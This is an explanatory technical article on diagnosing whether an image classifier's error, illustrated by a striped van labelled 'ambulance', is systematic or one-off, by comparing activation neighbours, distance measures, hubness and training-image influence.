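# Telling systematic errors from one-off errors in image classifiers by examining test images with similar activations

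## Systematic and one-off errors: what the distinction means

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A mistake may be systematic, meaning that it follows from a learned rule that will also affect other pictures, or one-off, meaning that it concerns that picture alone. One way to tell is to find the test images that the classifier represents most similarly to the misclassified one, and check whether it gets them wrong in the same way and for the same reason.

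A hypothetical classifier for street scenes labels a photograph of a white delivery van with an orange stripe along its side as "ambulance". The developer who notices this wants to know whether the classifier will make the same error on other white vans, on other striped vans, or only on this van at this angle and in this light.

### From image to label

The classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers of small computing units. The input is a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of each pixel. In the simplest design, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs the result, a single number called its activation. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. The last layer turns the vector it receives into a score for each class, and the classifier labels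 the image with the highest-scoring class.

The penultimate layer, just before that one, matters most here. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) write a classifier f as two functions, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the image x into its penultimate activations and h turns those activations into a confidence for a class. The final decision therefore depends on the image only through g(x), which in ResNet-50, a widely used network, is a list of 2,048 numbers. Two images with identical lists must get the same label, and two images with very similar lists usually do.

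A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels for a large set of labelled images, called the training set. Developers hold back other labelled images as a test set, which they use to measure how well the network labels images it was not trained on. For ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, researchers mostly use a validation set of 50,000 images as the test set. The van image is a false positive for the class "ambulance", meaning that the classifier wrongly assigned it to that class. It is also the query image, meaning the misclassified image under investigation.

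### A raised error rate on a group

A systematic error is a mistake on an image from a group that people can describe and that the classifier gets wrong clearly more often than comparable images. Plumb and colleagues call such a group a blindspot and require its images to share a concept that people can understand. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares images of one class with and without an attribute, and looks for a much higher error rate among those that have it.

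Suppose the test set holds 400 delivery vans, 20 of them with an orange stripe. The classifier labels 9 of the striped vans and 8 of the other 380 as "ambulance". The error rate is 45% for striped vans and about 2% for the rest, so the error on striped vans is systematic, even though the classifier labels more than half of them correctly. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), which separates errors on an individual image from errors on a class of images, also allows that an error on a class need not affect every member.

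Researchers choose how large the difference must be. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to fail on groups of images that shared an attribute, and counted the attempt as successful only if accuracy differed by at least 10% between images with and without the attribute. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, start with the classifier's expected error on a group and subtract the error that no classifier could avoid because the images are ambiguous. They also define a version for images misclassified as one particular class, which is the one needed for the van.

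The same researchers found a real error similar to the striped van example. They used an image generator to make pictures of minivans from written descriptions that varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, and searched for descriptions that led ImageNet classifiers to choose a different vehicle class. Given "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", the older network VGG16 labelled 25% of the pictures "snowplow". The newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1% of the same pictures, so the generator probably hadn't just drawn snowploughs. The two networks' error rates were closer on 16 real photographs that the team chose to match the description, where VGG16 made this error on 8 and ConvNeXt-B on 6.

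### Why "one-off" does not mean random

A trained network that has stopped learning is a fixed formula. Given the same image twice, it returns the same label twice, right or wrong, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Chance enters through the images that happen to arrive. Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

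where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The van photograph will therefore come out as "ambulance" every time. To call its error one-off can only mean that no wider group of images shares it.

Safety engineers use the words differently. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definitions in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles: random hardware errors occur unpredictably and follow a probability distribution, while a systematic error has a definite cause that only a change of design, manufacturing or procedure can remove. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classes software failures as systematic. In this sense every error of a fixed classifier is systematic, including the van's, so the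 word doesn't distinguish one error from another. The white paper adds that machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and so have random errors too, but this fits the training process, with its random starting weights and sampled data, better than the finished network.

The narrower distinction still matters in practice. Pai gives the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs on the ground. The system confirms a sign only when the network has detected it in enough of 12 successive camera images, so a miss in one image does little harm. But if the network fails on a whole kind of sign, it may miss the sign in all 12, and taking more images would not help much.

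### How the groups and the data decide the verdict

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on which group of images is examined. In the invented test set, the error rate is about 4% among all 400 delivery vans, which does not stand out, but 45% among the striped ones. If the group is narrowed further to striped vans seen from the front left at dusk, it may contain only the query image, and its error rate of 100% would be meaningless. With enough narrowing, every error would be systematic for the group of images exactly like it. A usable group needs a description that does not mention the errors and enough images for its error rate to be meaningful.

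Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm built to find high-error images might return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, and a developer who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that it fails on all pictures of zebras with people. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret such output, found that users formed different hypotheses about the same group of images. It also found that even when a description fitted most of the group, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all images matching that description.

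Descriptions can also be too broad. When Metzen and colleagues changed one attribute of the minivan pictures at a time, the network ViT-B/16 still labelled them "minivan". When they changed size, colour, weather and background together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures "snowplow". A developer who checked orange minivans and minivans in snow separately could easily have missed the problem.

A small test set can make a systematic error look like a one-off. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so its minivan photographs can cover at most 50 of the 18,720 descriptions formed by combining the five attributes in the minivan experiment. Someone who found one orange minivan labelled "snowplow" in that set would probably find no similar images and would classify the error as one-off. Even a modest search that finds no further errors proves little. If the classifier mislabelled a quarter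 of all striped vans, there would still be about a 6% chance that it labelled ten more striped vans correctly.

Calling an error "one-off" is therefore provisional, because it means only that nobody has found a group of similar errors in the data so far. One-off errors can also be mistaken for systematic ones, since anyone who tries enough groups will find some with a raised error rate by luck. This problem affects algorithms that search for error groups, which are sets of images that are similar in some representation and have a high error rate. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) follows much of the literature in calling such groups error slices, and notes that some of them reflect noisy failures rather than a systematic fault.

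### Two meanings of "spurious"

The word "spurious" is confusing here because people use it for nearly opposite things. A spurious error, like a spurious alarm, is a one-off error with no pattern behind it. A spurious correlation, however, produces repeated errors, because a classifier that relies on one tends to go wrong wherever the correlation breaks down.

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when coincidence or a third factor explains it and neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use that definition. Researchers usually ask instead whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does social harm.

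A correlation can also be both spurious and reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which predict each other because both follow the moon, though neither causes the other. The orange stripe may be similar, since in a city whose ambulances carry such stripes, a striped vehicle is more likely to be an ambulance. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation more narrowly, as an association between a class and an attribute that does not predict the class. Read literally, that definition would exclude the stripe. The broader definition, in which a spurious feature is an image property that correlates with a class without being part of it, is more useful for the van.

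*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documents the effects of relying on such features. It collects images that show only the feature, not the object, but that four ImageNet classifiers still assign to the object's class. The features include hands for "king snake" and trees or bushes for "groom". These errors are false positives, like the van, and they recur.

### Shortcuts and look-alikes

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, because it relies on something other than what its developers intended. They illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very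 well on new test images with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its performance drops to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

At least three rules would have passed the original test with the same score: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Only images that break the pattern can show which rule the classifier uses, and each rule needs a different kind of exception. For example, varying the size of the shapes tests for pixel counting, and moving them tests for the location rule.

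The van fits this pattern closely. If the training and test photographs come from a city where ambulances have orange stripes and hardly any delivery vans do, a network that relies on stripes will score almost as well as one that recognises ambulances. Only the few striped vans in the test set can distinguish the two networks, and they barely affect the average accuracy.

Systematic errors can also arise without a shortcut. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a French horn that a network labels "cornet". The network responded to the right object but missed a fine distinction between two brass instruments. It may well repeat this error on other French horns, so the error can be systematic. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of experts sorted the 378 genuine mistakes of one large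 network. The panel attributed 64% to confusion between similar classes and 13.8% to spurious correlation, such as the answer "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

The difference affects how to fix the error. Adding striped delivery vans to the training set should weaken a stripe rule, but no comparable change of background would help the classifier tell French horns from cornets. The van error itself is hard to classify. If the classifier also labels plain white vans as ambulances, it is probably confusing two vehicles of similar shape. If it also labels a striped bus "ambulance", the stripe is the more likely cause. If the stripe causes the error only on van-shaped vehicles, the case falls between the two categories, and Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes fit more than one. Peychev and colleagues, whose program sorts errors automatically,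 assign such cases to the less severe category, so similar classes take precedence over spurious correlation. Their figures may therefore understate how often spurious features contribute to errors.

Rarity alone can also cause systematic errors, without a misleading feature or a look-alike class. Liu and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier to recognise enlarged hearts using data in which only 2% of the positive examples were side views, and it did worse on side views.

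### When the classifier is not at fault

Sometimes the label in the test set is wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes and found that 298 were correct, unclear or the result of a bad label. In one of these, the network had called a yellow car without taxi markings a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis and found the same model with the same style of number plate. The striped van could likewise be a private ambulance without lettering.

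In other cases the image fits several labels. Peychev and colleagues show a picture of an ox in front of a barn and a fence, for which the only correct label in ImageNet is "ox". An ambulance parked behind the delivery van would create the same situation.

Neither outcome is rare. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images fitted more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Such cases are more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. Using the new annotations, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong, against 11.1% of all images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in the comparison get wrong, 61% had wrong labels, and a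 further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. These figures depend on who does the relabelling, since two independent efforts agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. They are still reason enough to check the label first, and a wrong label often shows up again when the developer compares the image with its neighbours.

### The steps of the procedure

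The steps below combine methods from research on explaining predictions through examples, finding groups of errors, shortcut learning and safety testing. No single paper defines a procedure for using similar activations to tell systematic errors from one-off errors.

1. Check the label of the query image, and whether other labels fit it too.
2. Compute the penultimate activations of the query image and of a collection of other images.
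3. Retrieve the activation neighbours, the images whose activation vectors lie closest to that of the query image.
4. See which neighbours show the same error and which ones the classifier gets right.
5. Search all the errors in the test set for groups, and check whether the query image belongs to one.
6. Identify the feature that the retrieved images share.
7. Test the suspected feature on new or altered images, with and without it.

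## How similarity between activations is measured

To find the activation neighbours of the striped van, a developer needs a list of numbers for every image and a rule for measuring the distance between two lists. The developer has several choices to make about both, and each can change which images count as neighbours.

### From images to a ranked list

The developer first runs every image in the collection through the classifier and records the activations of one layer. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned pattern detector at every position in the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions, or about 100,000 numbers. Pooling reduces each channel to a single number, usually the average over its positions, which gives the 2,048 penultimate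 activations. Pooling also removes most information about location, so two vans can match even if one has a stripe near the front and the other near the back, because the averages are about the same.

The next step is to normalise the activations, because some units regularly output 50 while others never exceed 1, and the large numbers would otherwise dominate any distance. Z-scoring subtracts each unit's mean over the collection and divides by its standard deviation, which gives all units a similar spread. L2 normalisation then divides each image's vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) applies both steps in that order. A drawback of z-scoring is that a unit that hardly varies, and whose small variations may be noise, gains as much influence as one that responds strongly to stripes.

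The program then computes the distance from the query image's vector to every other vector and returns the k images with the smallest distances. For 50,000 images with 2,048 activations each, this takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. The developer chooses k, often between 5 and 10.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors a and b:

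d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ),

where the sum runs over all units i. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors:

cosine distance(a, b) = 1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ = √( Σ aᵢ² ) is the length of a. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

The two can disagree. Suppose a layer has only three units, and the query van's activations are (4, 2, 0).

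| Image | Activations | Euclidean distance to the query | Cosine distance to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4, 0) | 4.47 | 0 |
| B | (3, 3, 1) | 1.73 | 0.08 |

Euclidean distance ranks image B first, while cosine distance ranks image A first because A's activations are exactly twice the query's. The choice of distance can affect the diagnosis. Suppose the last layer outputs "ambulance" rather than "delivery van" whenever the first activation exceeds the sum of the other two. The classifier then labels the query and image A "ambulance" and image B "delivery van". If all three pictures show vans, the top-ranked image is another error under cosine distance but a correct classification under Euclidean distance.

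Doubling all the activations doubles every class score, apart from a constant that the last layer adds to each. This normally makes the classifier more confident without changing the predicted class, which is a reason to prefer cosine distance when studying which class the network predicts. After L2 normalisation, cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance.

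The dot product, Σ aᵢbᵢ, is simpler than the cosine but works badly. In the example, it is 40 for image A and the query but only 20 for the query and itself, so image A would count as more similar to the query than the query itself. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 similarity measures on images, text and tabular data. In each of ten rounds, they trained a model, drew 500 test examples and retrieved the most similar training example for each. In one of their tests, a measure passed if the retrieved example belonged to the class the model predicted for the test example. With penultimate activations, the average pass rate was 88.0% for Euclidean distance and 88.8% for cosine distance, but only 57.9% for the dot product. They trace the dot product's failures to a few training examples with very long vectors, which score highly against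 queries of any class.

### Which layer to record

The choice of layer makes a much larger difference. *Using a Neural Network* (Menkovski, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the electronics company Philips, describes how early layers of a convolutional network usually respond to small features such as edges, middle layers to larger shapes, and the layers closest to the output to entire objects. Neighbours in an early layer therefore tend to share textures and colours. For the van, they might be other white, boxy things on grey backgrounds, regardless of their predicted labels. The network computes each class score as a single weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so images that are close together in that layer mostly get the same label.

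That closeness to the label is also a weakness, as another test by Hanawa and colleagues shows. They randomly assigned the ten classes of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of things such as cats, frogs and airplanes, to two groups. They trained a network to tell only the two groups apart, then checked whether the nearest training image came from the same original class as the query. With about five original classes in each group, a random pick from the right group would succeed about a fifth of the time. The table gives the results for MobileNetV2, the largest network they tested. The middle column comes from the earlier test, which kept all ten classes separate.

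| What the measure compares | Nearest image in the predicted class | Nearest image in the same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, cosine | 30% | 29% |
| Penultimate layer, Euclidean | 100% | 29% |
| Penultimate layer, cosine | 100% | 32% |
| All hidden layers, cosine | 97% | 71% |
| Gradients, cosine | 99% | 54% |

When cats and frogs had the same label, the penultimate layer had lost most of the information that distinguishes them. A developer who searches only that layer may therefore find that all the van's neighbours are "ambulances" without learning whether stripes, a boxy shape or a roof light made them neighbours. The loss is probably smaller in a network with 1,000 classes, which has to keep more distinctions to tell the classes apart.

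Combining all the hidden layers (those between the input and the class scores) raised the figure to 71%, but it can also pick up similarities unrelated to training. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this by ranking the same images with a trained network and with one whose weights were random. On handwritten digits, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78 when they used all layers and 0.24 when they used only the penultimate layer. The all-layer ranking therefore depended much more on the images themselves than on what the network had learned. For MobileNetV2, the all-layer correlation was only 0.02, so this problem does not affect the 71% result.

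### Comparing gradients

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the measure in the table's last row, which compares the images' gradients. An image's gradient describes how training would adjust all the network's weights to fit that image's label, and two images count as similar if training on them would adjust the weights in the same direction. This measure had the highest average score across all the data sets on both tests, 99.6% and 75.3%.

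It can nevertheless go badly wrong in a search for repeated errors. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that it reduces to

similarity = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′),

where cos is 1 minus the cosine distance, x and x′ are the two inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest). The same algebra holds for the last layer of a network, with the penultimate activations as inputs. In their tests, the query carries its predicted label and the training images carry their true ones.

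Suppose the classifier gives both the query van and a second striped van a probability of 80% for "ambulance" and 20% for "delivery van". With the predicted label "ambulance", the query's r is (−0.2, 0.2). With the true label "delivery van", the second van's r is (0.8, −0.8). These vectors point in opposite directions, so the measure puts the image with the same error at the bottom of the ranking. Using the true label for both vans solves the problem because it gives them the same r. A measure that scores well at matching the predicted class may therefore still be bad at finding shared mistakes.

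### Unlike images with the same activations

Two very different images can have identical penultimate activations, and the classifier must then give them the same label. The same is true of any earlier layer that no connection bypasses, because the later layers receive only that layer's output.

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, call this a feature collision and explain how it arises. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero:

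y = max(Wx + b, 0),

where x holds the previous layer's activations, W the weights and b a constant for each unit. A unit whose weighted sum is −0.1 and one whose sum is −50 both output 0. Any change to the image that only moves sums around below zero is therefore invisible to all later layers. Geometrically, the inputs that share one set of activations can fill a whole flat-sided region, with infinitely many members.

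Li and colleagues looked for such regions in VGG16. They started from a photograph of a church and recombined patches from other ImageNet pictures until the activations in a late layer nearly matched those of a picture of a cleaver. They did this five times and blended the results at random into 2,000 new images. The network put all 2,000 in the same class as the cleaver, with an average probability of 80%.

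When two images have close activations, the network processes them similarly, though a person may see no resemblance. If a photograph of a market stall is among the van's nearest neighbours, it may point to a difference that the network ignores. But Li and colleagues constructed their images by optimisation, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary photographs that look different have matching activations. Neighbours in a real test set also have close but never identical activations, and near the border between two classes a small difference is enough to change the label.

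### Comparing only some of the units

Two images can differ greatly in a few of the 2,048 units and still be close in overall distance. In an application that became a US patent in October 2022, Menkovski and colleagues propose comparing only a subset of the units in one layer. They give the example of a network that detects malignant nodules in lung scans, where some units may respond to a nodule's location and others to its shape. The user can pick the units, or a program can select those whose activations for the query are outside their normal range.

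The method then compares two images by their outputs and by the selected activations. It flags the pair if the activations are similar but the classifier gives different labels, or if the labels are the same but the activations are dissimilar. The classifier has probably misclassified one of the two images in a flagged pair. If the query image conflicts with most of the images it is compared with, the query is more likely to be the misclassified one.

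The rule needs no true labels, so a hospital could apply it to new scans, but it is less useful for telling systematic errors from one-off ones. If the classifier labels one striped van "ambulance" and a very similar one "delivery van", the rule flags them. If the classifier labels both "ambulance", the rule misses them because their activations and labels agree, even though this is the repeated error the developer is looking for. Comparing the vans with real ambulances might still expose both errors, provided the selected units respond differently to the vans than to the ambulances. False alarms are also likely, because front and rear views of an ambulance can activate different units while correctly sharing a label.

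### Binary codes

A network that processes three-dimensional medical scans may have hundreds of thousands of units. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, save memory and time by turning each activation into two bits. For each unit, they fit two bell curves to the distribution of its activations over all training images of a class. Each bit records whether a new image's activation falls within a set range around the centre of one of the curves. The distance between two images is the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which their codes differ, so 1001 and 1010 are 2 apart. However, an activation just outside a range gets the same code as one far outside it.

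Stano and colleagues tested the codes on brain scans of healthy people. They added artificial textures to particular brain regions, with several patterns in each of two classes, and trained a network to tell the classes apart, which it did with 99.3% accuracy. They then scored whether the retrieved scans had the same pattern as the query, giving the closest scan half of the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. With two patterns per class, the scores were between 0.87 and 0.94 for all three convolutional layers they tested. With four, the scores for the two classes rose from 0.48 and 0.42 in the earliest of the three layers to 0.71 and 0.69 in the last.

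This seems to contradict the CIFAR10 result, where adding earlier layers helped to recover the original classes. However, the deepest layer that Stano and colleagues tested came just before the penultimate layer, which had 128 units. Both results would make sense if the late convolutional layers separate subgroups best and the penultimate layer then merges those that share a label. A developer who wants to know why the van's neighbours are similar could try the last convolutional layer as well.

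Stano and colleagues also made heatmaps of the parts of each scan that contributed most to the decision. The codes clearly separated the patterns whose textured regions stood out in the heatmaps. Where retrieval mixed up two patterns, the network had probably not been relying on them, so the poor match was due to the network rather than a fault in the distance measure. HUDD, a tool for grouping errors, measures distances between heatmaps instead of activations.

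### Weighting activations by their contribution

Raw distances treat all units alike, but the last layer does not. It computes the score of a class as

score = Σ wᵢzᵢ + b,

where zᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ its weight for that class and b a constant. A unit that responds strongly to wet asphalt but has almost no weight for "ambulance" counts fully in a raw distance, though it barely affects the answer. The method of Caicedo and colleagues, called NObSP, compares contributions to the score of the predicted class instead. It also corrects for overlap. If two units both respond to the orange stripe, adding up their separate contributions would count the stripe twice, so the method isolates the part of each unit's contribution that the other units cannot account for.

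The researchers tested retrieval on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with the network ResNet-18. They used the 100,000 training images as the database and the 10,000 validation images as queries. For each query they retrieved the k = 8 nearest images and computed the class purity, the share of these neighbours whose true label equals the class predicted for the query. Mean purity was 0.654 for raw activations and 0.713 for contributions. Median purity was 0.875 for raw activations and 1 for contributions.

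The gain is modest, and part of it may come from how the contributions are calculated. They depend on the predicted class, so two images with the same prediction get the same weights and move closer together for that reason alone. It is also not quite clear how purity was calculated. By the definition, a misclassified image surrounded by examples of the wrong class has a purity of 1. Yet Caicedo and colleagues attribute the lower mean to misclassified images that have neighbours from the wrong class, which would lower purity only if they had compared the neighbours with the query's true class. Whether low purity can warn of errors, as they suggest, depends on which class they used. The average distance to the neighbours also fell from 0.855 to 0.408, but distances in two different spaces are not directly comparable.

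In one example, the network labelled a picket fence "space heater" with 0.90 confidence. The four nearest images by contribution were all space heaters, whose repeating grids resemble the slats of the fence. The four nearest by raw activations included two picket fences.

Judging by the contribution neighbours, the network probably chose "space heater" because something about evenly spaced bars counts as evidence for that class. Nothing in these neighbours indicates that the answer is wrong, so someone who saw only them might well trust it. The raw neighbours show that the penultimate layer still placed the image near other fences. Some of the information needed for the right answer was therefore present, but the last layer's weights still gave "space heater" a higher score. Neither list shows whether the error is systematic, because the neighbours are training images shown with their true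 labels. A developer would still need to look up what the network predicted for the two fences.

Raw activations also reflect similarities that are irrelevant to the label. For a correctly classified Arabian camel, the raw neighbours included African elephants, which are also large animals photographed outdoors, while the contribution neighbours were all camels. Caicedo and colleagues recommend using both kinds of retrieval together, and the fence example is a good reason to do so.

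### The classifier's own activations or another model's

A developer can also compare the images using a separate model. A popular choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns any picture into a vector, called an embedding. These embeddings show which images look alike, or at least would get similar captions, whereas the classifier's own activations show which images that classifier treats as alike.

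In the random-weights test, replacing the classifier with an untrained one would not change CLIP's ranking, so the correlation between the two rankings would be exactly 1, as it is for raw pixels. By this standard, an external embedding provides no information about how the classifier works. For the striped van, CLIP would probably return other white vans, some with stripes and some without. The classifier's own activations might return real ambulances and perhaps a striped bus, which would be much better evidence of what triggered the label.

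External embeddings, such as CLIP's, have an advantage for estimating an error rate because they don't depend on the classifier's predictions. Images close together in the classifier's penultimate layer tend to get the same label, so a search there around a van mislabelled "ambulance" favours vans with the same wrong label, which inflates the error rate. If a CLIP search returns ten striped vans and the classifier labels seven of them "ambulance", those seven were not selected for being mislabelled.

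CLIP can also miss the feature that caused an error. A classifier may respond to a faint texture or a camera artefact that no caption would mention. Images that share that feature would then be scattered across CLIP's embedding space, and a systematic error could look like a one-off.

### Hubs

Whichever vectors the developer uses, a few images tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Researchers call these images hubs, and they call images that are not among any other image's nearest neighbours antihubs. A program can find both by counting, for each image, how many other images have it among their k nearest neighbours. This count always averages k across all the images, so an image with a count far above k is a hub.

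Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, measured hubs in several widely used image embeddings, with k = 5. Without hubs, the most frequently retrieved 1% of images would turn up slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% would never turn up. The figures for ImageNet were much higher:

| Network | How much more often the top 1% turn up than the average image | Images that never turn up |
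|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12.6 times | 20% |
| Inception v3 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 times | 20% |

VGG16 and Inception v3 are image classifiers, so the problem affects a classifier's own activations. At the VGG16 rate, the 500 most frequent neighbours in a test set of 50,000 images would each appear in about 63 lists of neighbours, while 10,000 images would appear in none. The problem also affects external embeddings. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found the same imbalance in systems that search for videos by text, including one built on CLIP.

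Hubs arise from the geometry of high-dimensional vectors. Suppose the images form a roughly round cloud. In high dimensions, the lines from the centre of the cloud to any two images are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between the images is about the sum of their squared distances from the centre. An image slightly closer to the centre is therefore closer to nearly all the others. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) treats hubs as a property of high-dimensional data in general, not of particular data sets. Salvy and colleagues add that high dimension alone does not produce hubs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have none, because no region is denser than another. Collecting more images does not help if the density remains uneven.

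Hubness can make unrelated errors look systematic or a systematic error look isolated. *NeighborRetr* (2025) distinguishes good hubs, which mostly appear near images of their own class, from bad hubs, which appear near images of other classes. A bad hub that the classifier labels "ambulance" will appear beside many unrelated errors and suggest a pattern that does not exist. If the only other striped van with the same error is an antihub, it will not appear in the query's list, and the error will look isolated.

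L2 normalisation helps a little. It places all the vectors on a sphere, but usually not evenly. It reduced the figure for the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 and the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%, averaged over the embeddings that Salvy and colleagues tested. The evidence on z-scoring is mixed. *Contrastive Object Detection Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021) cites an earlier finding that z-scoring reduces hubs in image classification, but reports that it made an object detector less accurate. The detector used z-scoring during training, so this result is weak evidence about rescaling activations after training.

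A more effective correction takes account of how crowded each image's surroundings are:

d′(a, b) = d(a, b) / √( μₐ · μ_b ),

where μₐ is the average distance from a to its own nearest neighbours, and μ_b the same for b. A hub usually has close neighbours and so a small μ, which makes its corrected distances larger. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating the correction about ten times worked best in all 17 combinations of data and embedding that they tried. It brought the figure for the top 1% down to 1.7 and left almost no antihubs. The repeated correction comes from earlier work on image search, and Salvy and colleagues adapted it for judging image generators. Their experiments do not cover the diagnosis of classifier errors.

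A developer can at least check for hubs with little computation, by running the same search for a few thousand random images and counting how often each of the van's neighbours appears. The developer can learn very little about the van from a neighbour that appears in a large share of these searches. Free software such as *scikit-hubness* (2019) does the counting and offers several corrections.

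## Which images to search: test data, training data or a larger pool

Even with the same distance measure, the images nearest the striped van may be other mislabelled vans in one collection and irrelevant images in another. A developer would normally search the test set, but the training set can help explain where an error came from, and a large pool of web images can help when the test set is too small.

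### Why the test set comes first

Test images have labels, so the developer can see whether the classifier got each neighbour right. The classifier's errors on them also indicate how it will behave on new images.

Training images have labels too, but the classifier gets most of them right because it trained on them. Suppose the training set contains 12 striped delivery vans. The classifier may label 11 correctly because it has memorised details of those photographs, such as a shop sign in the background, while still treating a stripe as evidence for "ambulance". A search of the training set would then return mostly correct neighbours, and the error would look like a one-off. Memorised details don't help with the 20 striped vans in the test set, and the classifier mislabels 9 of them.

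Test images gradually lose this advantage if the developer repeatedly changes the classifier in response to the same test errors, because doing so fits the classifier to the test set. It therefore makes sense to set some errors aside at the start and look at them only after a repair.

### Which training images caused the error

Training images are better for finding out where the classifier learned a mistake. Kabra, Robie and Branson, in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, measure how much each training image affects a given prediction. For a classifier with two classes, they define the influence of a training image x′ on a test image x as

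J(x′ → x) = E[h(x) | D₁] − E[h(x) | D₀],

where h(x) is the classifier's answer for x, either 1 or 0. D₁ is the training set with x′ labelled 1, and D₀ is the same set with x′ labelled 0. E is the average over all the reasonable classifiers that training could produce. If changing the label of one training van from "delivery van" to "ambulance" always changes the answer for the query van in the same way, the influence is 1. If it makes no difference, the influence is 0.

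The training images that most influenced an error can help explain it. If some are mislabelled, the wrong labels may have caused the error. If no training image has much influence, the training set probably lacks similar examples, and the developer should add some. If many correctly labelled images from both classes have influence, the classifier's features may be too poor to separate the classes in that region of feature space.

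These diagnoses don't show whether the error is systematic. One mislabelled van might affect only the images most like it, while a hundred could teach the classifier a general rule. A lack of similar examples often affects every image of a rare kind, but the query might also be the only image of its kind.

Computing influence directly is impractical, since it means training new classifiers for every training image, and ImageNet has more than a million of them. Kabra and colleagues approximate it by collecting many classifiers that do about equally well on the training data. They define the distance D between two images as the share of these classifiers that give them different answers, and show that

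D(x, x′) ≈ ½ (1 − J(x′ → x)).

A distance of 0 means full influence. Two unrelated images get different answers about half the time, which means no influence. The researchers built a fast version for boosting, a method that combines many simple rules into one classifier. With 11,407 training examples, it took 22 seconds to prepare and 2 seconds to compare one example with 1,000 others.

This measure found influential images better than a plain distance between feature vectors did. Changing the labels of the images it selected also had a much larger effect on the prediction. The nearest training image therefore may not be the one that caused the error, so a developer has reason for caution when searching the training set by activations alone. Later methods turn influences into vectors, called influence embeddings, to group many errors at once.

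Kabra and colleagues also applied the measure to ImageNet, using activations from a convolutional network as the features. They took the four nearest neighbours of several misclassified images as a sign that the network relied heavily on the background. But the measure reflects a boosted classifier built on those activations, and the network's own last layer might weight them differently.

### Tracing an error to parts of training images

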